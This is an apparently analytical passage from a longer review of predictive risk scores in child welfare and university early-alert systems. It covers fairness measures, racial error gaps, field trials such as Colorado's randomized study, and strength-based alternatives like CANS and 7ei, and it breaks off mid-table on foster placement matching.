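Calibration matters when there isn't enough help for everyone. A university with 50 places in a tutoring programme will want to give them to the 50 students most likely to fail. If a score of 0.60 means a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in the other, some places will go to the wrong students.

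A hotline flag can lead to an investigation that burdens a parent but may also protect a child, so an agency can't justify itself with one measure. It should publish false positive and false negative rates for each group, along with calibration, and explain which gap it has decided to accept. Oregon partly did this when it reported how its correction changed both kinds of error.

### Graduates whom models expected to fail

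*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) gives the full error rates from the national study of American students mentioned earlier. The data came from a survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002, and the study included only those who had gone to a four-year college. It used 27 common predictors, including grades, family background and facts about the high school.

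They trained four kinds of model (decision tree, random forest, logistic regression and support vector machine) on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. The models were about equally accurate, at 77% on average. These are the random forest's errors:

| | Graduated, but predicted to fail | Did not graduate, but predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Asian students | 6% | 73% |
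| White students | 12% | 65% |
| Black students | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic students | 21% | 28% |

The first column shows the false positives, which Gándara and colleagues call false negatives because they treat graduating as the positive result. If a college used this model for admissions, it would turn away about one in five of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated, compared with one in eight of the white applicants who would have graduated.

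If the college used the model for early alerts, the second column would matter more, and the disadvantage would shift to white and Asian students. The model would miss about two thirds of the white students and three quarters of the Asian students who were going to leave without a degree. Gándara and colleagues accept that biased predictions could direct more support to Black and Hispanic students, but warn that staff may come to expect those students to fail.

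The error rates and each group's graduation rate can be combined to calculate how often the model's predictions of failure were correct. They were correct for about three quarters of the Black students predicted to fail, but only about half of the white students. By this measure, the model was less fair to white students. The measures conflict here, as they did in the worked example, because the groups graduated at different rates, 72% for white students and 56% for Black students.

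As noted earlier, none of the corrections that the researchers tried removed the disparities, but some of the four did better than others. Two change the data before training:

- Reweighting gives more influence to under-represented cases, such as Black students who graduated. It made very little difference.
- Disparate impact removal alters the other predictors so that they reveal less about a student's race. It reduced the bias against Black students most clearly, but removed only part of the bias in favour of Asian students.

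The other two build fairness into the training:

- Exponentiated gradient reduction repeatedly retrains the model under a fairness constraint. It worked best and narrowed the gaps on all four of the study's measures.
- A meta fair classifier looks for the most accurate model that satisfies chosen fairness rules. It narrowed the gaps in error rates but did not make the groups' predicted graduation rates more equal.

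The first three methods lowered accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. The meta classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points. Such a gain is very unusual for a method that adds restrictions, so someone should replicate the result before a college relies on it. The survey had fewer Black and Hispanic students, so their results varied more from one random split to the next, and small differences between the methods may not hold up.

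### Virginia's community colleges

Most research on student models, including Gándara and colleagues' work, finds that the models underestimate how well Black students will do. Bird, Castleman and Song reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023), largely because they used a different measure.

The researchers built two logistic regression models from the records of Virginia's community college system. One predicted whether a student would get at least a C in a course, and they tested it on 754,209 course enrolments from 2019. The other predicted whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years, and they tested it on 62,618 students. Neither model used race. The table shows results for the course model. The first row covers everyone in the riskiest 30% of scores, and the other two use the researchers' own cut-off for predicting that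 a student will not pass.

| Course model | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, among the riskiest 30% | 53.8% | 47.2% |
| Flagged, among those who did not pass | 52.4% | about 60% |
| Did not pass, among those flagged | 49.3% | about 56% |

The first row shows that Black students in the riskiest group failed more often than white students in the same group. The gap appeared at nearly every score, so the model underestimated Black students' risk. The second row, read alone, suggests that Black students get more than their share of help. Both results can be true because many more Black students had low predicted scores. A threshold therefore caught more of the Black students who failed, even though a Black student just above it was often at greater risk than a white student just below it.

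Bird and colleagues prefer calibration because colleges have limited support, and a change in the model mostly affects students near the threshold. To measure the bias, they added the riskiest unflagged Black student to the flagged group and removed the least risky flagged white student, repeating the swap until the flagged Black and white students had the same success rate. If the college helped the riskiest 10% in the course model, the swaps would increase the number of Black students flagged by 23.3% and reduce the number of white students flagged by 14%. This method can't correct a live system because it requires knowing who passed.

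The degree model had a much smaller gap, with success rates of 4.1% for white students and 3.4% for Black students in the riskiest 30%. Its bias was concentrated among the students at greatest risk, and in the working paper it was nearly four times as large for the riskiest tenth as for the riskiest half. In the revised journal version, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) put it at more than five times as large and found the reverse pattern in the course model. Adding race as a predictor reduced the bias in the course model but slightly increased it in the degree model, so a college can't assume that a remedy that works in one model will work in another.

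The researchers also looked for the cause of the bias in the course model. Training the model on equal numbers of Black and other students made little difference, and separate models for popular courses did not help either. The length of a student's record mattered more. The bias was more than twice as large among first-term students as among returning ones, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. High school transcripts or a survey on arrival might supply some of the information missing from new students' records, though the researchers did not test this.

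Most of these checks need only the students' scores and their later results. A college that buys its early alert system could therefore run them without seeing the vendor's model, as long as the contract gives it the raw scores.

### Accuracy by race in child welfare

Comparable figures are harder to find for child welfare. In its 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services focuses on racial gaps in decisions. It reports that the gap in investigation rates narrowed after screeners began using its tool. That suggests screeners now treat Black and white families with the same score more alike, but it doesn't show that the score is equally accurate for both.

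The closest evidence on that question is the county's comparison with hospital records, in which the high-risk label was less strongly linked to injuries for Black children than for others. If the score overstates the danger to some Black children, investigators will still visit more Black families whose children are safe, even when families with the same score get the same treatment. Calibration and error rates by race for the version in use would help settle this, though they would still depend on which children the courts removed.

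Los Angeles has looked for risk scores that were too low. Its staff reviewed 40 referrals involving 81 Black children whom the hotline had sent for investigation although the model put them in the lower half for risk. They chose only cases with no allegation of physical or sexual abuse, no substantiated finding and no services opened afterwards, so the investigations looked avoidable. The reviewers nevertheless considered them appropriate because many of the families needed follow-up or services. Many of the reports involved domestic violence. Without a similar review of white families, the exercise can't show whether the model underestimates risk more often for one group.

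In July 2025, three Los Angeles offices began using low scores to find reports that they might close without a full investigation. The model and extra safety rules selected 378 of 2,005 investigations in the first five months. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that staff in all three offices found neglect cases among the 378 in which the caller's account clearly required an investigation. Typically, the family's score was low because it had little history with the agency. As with Virginia's first-term students, the model had the least information about people new to the system.

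## What staff and institutions do with a score

Whether a wrong flag harms a family or a correct one helps a child depends on what staff and institutions do in response. Staff can overrule most risk scores, so a model's error rates don't show what happens to the people it scores. To find that out, researchers have watched hotline staff at work, compared decisions before and after a tool was introduced, and run randomized trials.

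### When the hotline showed wrong scores

For more than a year after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a technical fault made database queries return zeros for some facts about families, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. Showing screeners wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova to study how staff responded to them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They used county records of 11,802 referrals that screeners were free to accept or turn away.

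The tool changed which families screeners chose for investigation. They sent investigators to 58% of the highest-risk cases before they had it and to 71% afterwards, while the overall share of cases investigated stayed at about 45%. Screeners still used their own judgment alongside the scores.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High-risk flag (all cases) | 66% |
| High-risk flag that should not have appeared | 57% |
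| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |

The extra investigations in the last row look well chosen. The county later opened cases for more than half of those families, compared with 15% of the other investigated families with the same displayed scores.

Screeners had heard the call and could still look up the family's records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned the job without a score, and someone who has always worked with one might not do as well. The figures also don't show that anyone noticed a mistake, because a screener who read the file and paid little attention to the score would have made much the same decisions. Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than too high, and they still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged cases.

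According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, senior workers at a child abuse hotline are far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other details of the case are the same.

### Guessing what the model knows

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on about 37 hours spent observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. The tool had been in use for five years but still caused tension, and many of the workers thought its design missed a chance to complement their skills. The tool shows a number without reasons, so they relied on their own beliefs about what it could and could not do. They felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it. They also knew that it predicted removal within two years, which was not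 what they were trying to decide.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool much like Allegheny's and randomly gave some teams access to it. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report before looking up its score.

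If the score matched their decision, staff said so and moved on. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but had little use for the ones in between. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores "useless". The screen also showed the predicted chance of foster placement at each score, so they could have seen what a 12 meant, but no one discussed it.

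Caseworkers who were surprised by a score usually looked for a fault in the tool. They were sometimes right, because the model did not use the current report and so could not account for an injury the caller had just described. But they were also wrong at times, such as when they assumed the model counted parents' criminal records. Some admitted that they had not read the training material or did not know which records the tool used.

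High scores changed only two decisions among the 207 reports, a small share even though only some of the reports came with a score. In one case, a team saw a score of 16 and decided to investigate cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and alerted the colleagues who were already handling a different report about the same child. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical link between the scores and the teams' decisions.

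The tool was new at the time and the caseworkers knew about the recording, so their behaviour may have changed since. The order of the steps could also matter, because people who have already agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it. Staff who supply the data themselves can also change the score instead of ignoring it, as some caseworkers in Wisconsin did by altering CANS ratings.

### Two findings on race

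Studies of the Allegheny tool seem to disagree about racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that workers reduced racial disparities in the algorithm's results. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that the algorithm reduced racial disparities in the workers' results.

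Cheng and colleagues compared workers' real decisions with a hypothetical policy under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and no one else. They chose this comparison because critics feared that the county might one day automate screening to save money. In their original figures, the gap between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the policy and 9 under the workers' decisions. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the results using better data that the county sent later.

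| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but the algorithm alone was no longer more accurate than the workers. Its accuracy was 51.0% against their 46.5% in the first analysis, and 48.4% against 50.4% in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is better.

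In the new data, the hypothetical policy would also investigate about 59% of Black and white children, while workers investigated about 47%, so the two rows do not compare equal numbers of investigations. In the original data, however, the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every threshold from 10 to 20.

Workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison term ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The model did not limit its use of records this way, and its later versions counted any past stay in the county jail. Saxena and Guha find it ironic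 that screeners must now correct the bias of a tool that was supposed to help them.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions on 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019, before and after the county adopted the tool. Before the tool, workers investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving only white children. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. For referrals with the same score and similar details, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1. Among referrals with the highest scores, which the county investigates by default, the gap fell by 6 points, or about two thirds.

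Both findings can be true because the baseline is the algorithm in one and the workers' earlier decisions in the other. Suppose a county receives reports about 100 Black and 100 white families, and its tool gives high scores to 50 of the Black families and 30 of the white ones. Before they have the tool, workers investigate 80% of the Black families who would score high, 60% of the white families who would, and 20% of everyone else. Once they can see the scores, they investigate 80% of high-scoring families of either race.

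| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Algorithm alone | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 50 | 38 | 12 |

Giving the algorithm to workers narrows the gap by a third because it leads them to treat high-scoring families more similarly. The algorithm alone would have widened the gap slightly.

The two studies differ on how large the gap was before the tool. Stapleton and colleagues put it at 7.8 points and Rittenhouse and colleagues at 10.9, though both found a gap of between 7 and 8 points afterward. The "before" period began in 2015 for Stapleton and colleagues and in 2010 for Rittenhouse and colleagues, and one study counted children while the other counted referrals. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool arrived and then grew again,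 although the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. The tool probably reduced the gap, but the size of the reduction depends on which earlier years are used for comparison.

The tool may also have narrowed the racial gap in removals. Before the county adopted it, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports, which the county must investigate, as a control group. They estimated that the tool reduced the gap by 1.7 points, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

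A smaller gap could still be bad for children if it came from missing more children in danger or investigating more safe families. Rittenhouse and colleagues used later records to check whether either had happened.

| Share of all neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned away, then a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
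| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure improved, which is encouraging, but both measures depend on what caseworkers and courts decided. Two of the three researchers also helped build the tool.

NCCPR (2019) objects that a county misses the point if it narrows the gap by investigating more white children. That happens in the invented example, where all six extra investigations are of white families. The county's figures are less clear-cut, because the share of Black children investigated barely changed and the share of white children rose by less than half a percentage point. Whether extra investigations of white families are a drawback depends on whether those children needed a visit.

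### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether a score protects children comes from a trial with 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), tested a tool that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time someone reported it, between November 2020 and March 2022, and kept it in that group if someone reported it again.

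Teams of about five workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They heard the full report, and then one of them looked up the family in the tool, which showed each child's score from 1 to 20 for roughly half of the households and nothing for the rest. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Workers did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

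Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. The agency's decisions affect these records much less than they affect foster placements. They started counting 30 days after the first report, so that check-ups prompted by an investigation would not be counted as harm. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
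|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency admission | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

Injuries fell by about 34 admissions per 1,000 children. None of the six results is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but all are in the same direction. An index that combines them is narrowly significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them.

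The largest effect was on the children with the worst records. Without the score, 15 in 1,000 were in the top 1% of the harm index, compared with about 6 in 1,000 with it. This test was not part of the original plan either. Temporary outages of the tool provided a useful check. When a team couldn't see a score it should have had, the children did no better than the control group.

Teams with the score did not investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes support this, as those written with the score had more discussion of who lived in the home and how the new allegation fitted with the past. Investigations also shifted towards children who later came to harm. Their explanation is plausible but less certain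 than the effect on hospital visits, because the trial randomized access to the score and not what the teams talked about.

In Douglas County, teams looked up the score after they had decided, while teams in this trial looked it up before their discussion. That may be why the score made more difference in this trial, but neither study tested whether the order mattered.

The results on race are promising but rest on only about 170 Black children out of 4,681. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, they investigated the two groups at about the same rate. The researchers did not detect more harm among those Black children, but some of the groups they compared had as few as 23 members, so they could easily have missed an increase.

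The score also appeared to shrink gaps in the harm index by 50% to 80% between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts of the paper had reported a highly significant joint result, which came from an error in how the statistical software handled the data.

Vaithianathan's research centre both built the score and ran the trial's random assignment, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the wider research programme. Random assignment and a published plan limit how much these ties could have affected the results. An independent team should repeat the trial in a county with more Black families.

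### When a score leads to more removals

A second trial had quite different effects on decisions. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer attention. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but treated lower-risk children much as before. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

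The drop in reports could mean that children were safer, but some of it may have occurred because children in foster care were no longer at home for neighbours to worry about. Removal is also far harder on parents than an investigation. The Colorado trial produced better outcomes with no detectable increase in removals, but it was too small to rule one out.

Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1% after agencies adopted predictive tools. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. This is evidence that the tools do not always increase intervention in minority families. Because the measure depends on caseworkers confirming maltreatment, it does not show that fewer children were maltreated.

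### Alerts and advising at universities

Universities have found it much easier to identify struggling students than to help them. In their review, McConvey and colleagues found only one study of such help, *From Prediction to Impact* (Dawson, Jovanović and colleagues, 2017). An Australian university had used a model based on student records, course website activity and marks to find students at risk of leaving. Of 11,160 students who enrolled between 2012 and 2014, the model identified 1,868, and staff contacted them to offer support.

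In a simple comparison, the programme appeared to improve retention slightly. When the researchers used a model that better accounted for differences between students, the effect disappeared. The students whom staff reached may already have been more likely to stay. A university that checked only the simple comparison could have paid for the programme for years without knowing that it had no measurable effect.

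*Early Warning Systems for More Effective Student Counselling in Higher Education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial at a large Dutch university. Counsellors saw risk information for some first-year students but not for others. The system was good at identifying students who were likely to leave, but it gave counsellors no guidance on what to do. Students whose counsellors could see the information dropped out just as often as the others and earned no more credits.

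A larger American trial, covering about 10,000 low-income and first-generation students at 11 public universities, combined analytics with more intensive advising. The research organisation Ithaka S+R evaluated it in *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (2021) and found no significant benefit across the whole group after four years. But students in the programme at Georgia State University, which led the project, earned better grades and more credits. Georgia State had years of practice with this kind of advising, so it may have done it better than the others.

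Even there, the trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the extra attention. A university could test whether its score is useful by giving the same advising to two groups, one picked by the score and the other picked at random from students who had asked for help. If both groups gained equally, the university could stop paying for the software. Few frontline staff use the AI features in their advising software, which limits how much those features can help students stay enrolled.

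### Fifty places for two hundred students

Some universities have help that works, but too little of it. Suppose 200 students will fail without a tutor and there are 50 tutoring places. A poor model might give 20 of the places to these students. A perfect model would give them all 50, which reaches 30 more students but still leaves 150 without a tutor. Child welfare agencies have the same problem. In both Allegheny County and the Colorado trial, the score changed which families workers investigated but not how many.

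Two papers from 2026 argue that ranking people more strictly can also increase inequality when help is scarce. Guha co-wrote both papers, as well as both of the literature reviews. The first paper, *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026), compares two ways to share out a limited service. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next one. Under weighted sharing, each category gets a fixed part of the budget.

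In a hypothetical city, two groups of 100 families each need support workers. Group A has 9 families in the top risk category, 21 in the second and 70 in the third. Group B has 1 in the top category, 9 in the second and 90 in the third. The city assigns workers strictly by risk category, highest first, and picks families at random within the last category it reaches.

| Support workers available | Group A helped | Group B helped | Difference in points | Ratio |
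|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 120 | 65% | 55% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 8 | 9 |

As the budget shrinks from 40 places to 10, the difference in percentage points between the groups falls but the ratio triples, leaving families in group A nine times as likely to get help as families in group B. A report that gave only the difference would make the smallest budget look fairer than the one before it, though it might not feel fairer to a family in group B.

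If the city gave half of its budget to the top category, 30% to the second and 20% to the third, the ratio with 10 places would be about 3, but only 5 of the 10 families at greatest risk would get a support worker. Moon and Guha's model can show how the two rules divide a budget, but the city still has to decide how much extra risk it will accept to leave no category out.

In the second paper, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, add the accuracy of the score. They describe a score Y as a mixture of a person's real risk Z and random noise ε:

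Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

The number ρ runs from 0, where the score is pure noise, to 1, where it matches the real risk exactly. Anyone whose score is above a threshold t gets the service. If the groups' average risks differ by Δ, the ratio between their chances of selection, D, grows roughly like this when t is high:

D ∝ e^(t × ρ × Δ)

Scarcity raises t and accuracy raises ρ. Because the formula multiplies them, each makes the other's effect larger. In one of their simulations, the groups had average risks of 0.8 and 0.3, with the same spread. Those averages give the following ratios for two groups of equal size:

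| Share of people who get the service | Very noisy score (ρ = 0.2) | Perfect score (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 3.9 |

With a noisy score, some people from the lower-risk group are selected by mistake, which keeps the groups' chances of selection closer together. A perfect score would eliminate those mistakes, so the ratio between the groups' chances would grow. Removing bias from the data would not prevent this, because it happens even if the remaining difference in risk is completely real.

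Moon and colleagues tested the idea on 37,201 case notes from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, covering 583 families from 2022 to 2025. A small language model labelled each note by whether it described progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes that did not. Families served by inner-city teams averaged 0.443, compared with 0.385 for outer teams.

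The researchers then simulated choosing a few families for extra help, adding different amounts of noise to the scores. The ratio between the two areas generally grew as places became scarcer and the scores less noisy. The results fluctuated when very few families were chosen, as expected with only 583 to choose from. The researchers found the same pattern, with less fluctuation, in a model of deaths among more than 130,000 American breast cancer patients.

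The Toronto agency did not use such a ranking to hand out services, so the study shows what the ranking could do, not what happened to any family. The score also measures whether staff wrote about progress, which may reflect a team's note-taking as much as the danger to a child.

The mathematics is sound, but it is a weak argument for keeping scores inaccurate. If families in the inner city need more help, a noisy score narrows the gap by giving some of their places to families who need it less. The argument is stronger when the score leads to something people want to avoid. A very accurate ranking of families for investigation could send nearly every investigator to one neighbourhood. If the records exaggerate the danger there, as in the Northside example, a more precise model of those records would concentrate the mistakes there too.

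## Strength-based alternatives and how they have fared

Some critics object to ranking families by danger at all, however accurate the ranking. They want tools that record people's abilities and supports, or that aim at a good outcome. They argue that a model built only from negative facts can't give a family credit for its supports, and that staff who see a list of problems will think worse of the people it describes. They also object that a tool designed to avoid harm does little to improve anyone's life. Agencies have tried several alternatives, with results that are mostly modest or unmeasured.

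### From social work to software

The argument began in social work in the 1980s, when a group at the University of Kansas that included Ann Weick, Charles Rapp and Dennis Saleebey complained that their profession had come to define people by their problems. Under their "strengths perspective", a social worker asks a mother what she wants for her children and who has helped her before, and they plan from her answers. The group offered this as a way of working with people, not of predicting who would come to harm.

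According to Saxena and Guha, child welfare agencies traditionally looked at the dangers and protective factors in each family to plan its care, but with predictive models, a family's risk came to mean how closely its recorded traits matched those of families in earlier cases.

Families and staff made a similar complaint in the workshops behind *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019). According to Saxena and colleagues, participants were uncomfortable with algorithms, thought the systems judged families by their deficits, and questioned the bias in the data. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the lead developers of Allegheny County's tool, co-wrote the paper, so the complaint was not reported only by opponents of risk scoring.

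A year later, the child welfare review found that few models used a child's strengths. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) then argued in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that algorithms should aim for strength-based outcomes and account for the people and institutions around a child.

*Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), by Stapleton and colleagues, examined whether agencies should use predictive models at all. In seven workshops, 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it worried that the models would make existing problems worse. They suggested other uses of data, as well as alternatives that needed little or no technology.

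The workshops are good evidence of what people dislike about risk scores. They can't show that a strength-based tool would treat families better, because none of the participants was using one.

### What a grandmother does to the score

A deficit-based model can give a family a low score when risk factors are absent. In the invented county's model, a family with none of the three case risk factors has an estimated 2% chance of foster placement. But the model doesn't account for a family's supports, so it can't distinguish between two families with the same risk factors when only one of them has help.

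Suppose 100 families have the same record as Family A, and so the same estimate of 35%. In 60 of them, a grandmother can take the children when the parents are struggling.

| | Families | Child later placed | Estimate without the new field | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother can help | 60 | 12 | 35% | 20% |
| No such relative | 40 | 23 | 35% | 57.5% |
| All | 100 | 35 | 35% | 35% |

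At the county's 30% threshold, the old model flags all 100 families. With the new field added, it flags only the 40 without a grandmother. Of the 60 families it no longer flags, 48 did not need a flag, but courts later remove children from the other 12.

Adding strengths such as family support to a calibrated risk model does not change the average score. The model can lower the scores of families with support only by raising the scores of those without it. The scores become more precise, but a parent with no relatives nearby is scored as a higher risk.

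The effect in a real model could be much smaller than in this example. A field for stable housing adds nothing if the model already has one for homelessness. When the ACLU team removed whole groups of predictors from Allegheny County's model, its ranking hardly got worse, and adding strengths might make just as little difference. An agency could test this by training the same model with and without the strengths, then counting how many families cross the threshold and how many of those changes are correct. But it would first need records in which staff had noted the strengths consistently.

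### Staff attitudes and the choice of target

There is little evidence that deficit-based scores turn staff against families. In the Colorado trial, teams that could see a risk score did not investigate more families than teams that could not. The experiment with Polish caseworkers showed that wording can harden opinions, but it did not vary the facts. A better test would give two groups of caseworkers the same file, with the family's supports removed from one group's copy.

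Critics are on firmer ground about the target outcome. According to Moon and colleagues, earlier reviews and workshops found that predicting maltreatment diverges from the larger goal of improving children's welfare. Designers can't close that gap by simply renaming the outcome. If the invented county predicted that a child would *not* enter foster care, the fitted weights would be the old ones with their signs reversed:

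z = 4.0 − 0.5 × (earlier reports) − 0.8 × (child under three) − 1.1 × (drug treatment record)

Family A's estimate would be a 65% chance of staying together instead of a 35% chance of placement. The families' ranking and the model's errors would stay the same. A university makes the same cosmetic change when it renames its dropout model a retention model.

To make a meaningful change, designers must predict something more than the absence of the outcome the old model predicted, such as whether a foster child will still be living with her sister a year later. These targets are more useful once a case is open. A hotline screener has to decide whether a child is in danger right now, and a prediction about the child's friendships won't help with that.

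### How Wisconsin used a strengths scale

The CANS questionnaire is close to what the critics want, at least in design. It covers a child's strengths as well as needs. Its creators meant it to help people share what they knew about a child and agree on a plan of care, not to predict anything.

Wisconsin added an algorithm to the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) questionnaire to set foster care levels and payments and to recommend mental health services. Saxena and Guha report that the algorithm uses caseworkers' ratings of a child's risks and needs but not their ratings of the child's strengths. Versions elsewhere may differ, since the child welfare review cites a published CANS algorithm as its example of a model that uses strengths.

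The evidence on how staff used the tool comes from two papers about a private non-profit agency with about 900 families and 1,300 children. The first author sat in on dozens of meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Both papers appear to draw on the same interviews, so they amount to one study. Some percentages in the earlier paper don't match their counts (it gives 18 of 20 as 80%), and neither paper includes interviews with families.

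Saxena and colleagues report that 17 of the 20 staff recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool". Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months. If a foster mother takes a boy to therapy and football practice and he becomes calmer, his rated needs and her pay both fall. One supervisor complained that excellent foster parents got half as much as those "who are putting in no energy".

Many caseworkers responded by changing the ratings. They thought the basic rate was too low, and they wanted to keep good foster parents because good homes were scarce and each move harms a child. They also faced pressure from foster parents who treated the job as a business. A supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the payment without drawing attention.

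Staff also altered scores when CANS recommended a residential centre and every centre was full, changing them to fit a group home or foster home that had a bed. One child had a severe mental health crisis every holiday season, during which a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores before the crisis began.

Some of these changes helped children, but they made the data much less useful. A model trained on the ratings would partly predict what caseworkers thought a foster home should be paid. Counting strengths in the algorithm would not fix this, and it could make things worse as long as pay depends on need. For example, if a girl's new friendships lowered her rated level of need, the foster parents who had encouraged them would lose money.

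Staff had fewer complaints about the questionnaire itself. Twelve of the 20 found the first assessment most useful, because it gave them a baseline before anyone had much reason to adjust it. A clinical therapist told Saxena and Guha that CANS was fine as a structure for discussing a child. She objected to entering the answers into a computer and then making decisions when the score did not improve, because children often behave worse when they first start therapy.

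### A tool without a total score

The same agency also built its own tool, 7ei (Seven Essential Ingredients), based on trauma-informed care, which interprets a child's behaviour in light of what has happened to them. A team scores seven areas, including the child's relationships, ability to manage emotions, and sense of identity and purpose, as well as caregivers' capacity to help. Supervisors then watch for changes. If a child's ability to manage emotions gets worse, for example, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do.

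The scores do not predict an outcome or set anyone's pay. Managers refused to combine them into one index because they thought a single figure would make staff more likely to manipulate the assessment. Only one person on each team learns the scoring rules, so the others are free to discuss the child.

Staff generally liked 7ei, and some said it led to better results. Saxena and colleagues also cite research that links the agency's approach to more stable placements and more permanent homes. But the agency introduced the tool along with extensive training, specialist supervision and regular meetings, any of which could have helped on its own. Neither paper compares its cases with similar cases elsewhere.

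The tool also could not fix the agency's other problems. A program director said the only people she could hire were new graduates, who had not yet learned to ask the right questions on a home visit. Parents might do everything the team asked, and the district attorney's office could still oppose the children's return. An agency that copied the form without paying for the meetings and training would probably get little from it.

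### Matching children with homes

Matching algorithms use facts about the foster or adoptive parents as well as the child. The child welfare review included two matching studies. One of them, a Kansas project by Moore and colleagues, was the only publication in the review to use caseworkers' traits or foster parents' training and past performance as predictors. This design partly answers the complaint that models are built to find faults only in the family. But the choice of predictors does not show that children stayed longer in the homes the tool suggested.

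A simple matching tool estimates how likely each placement is to last and looks for the combination of placements with the highest total likelihood. Suppose two children need homes and two homes have room.

| Chance the placement lasts a year | Home X | Home Y |
|---|---|---|
| Girl, aged 8 | 90% | 60% |
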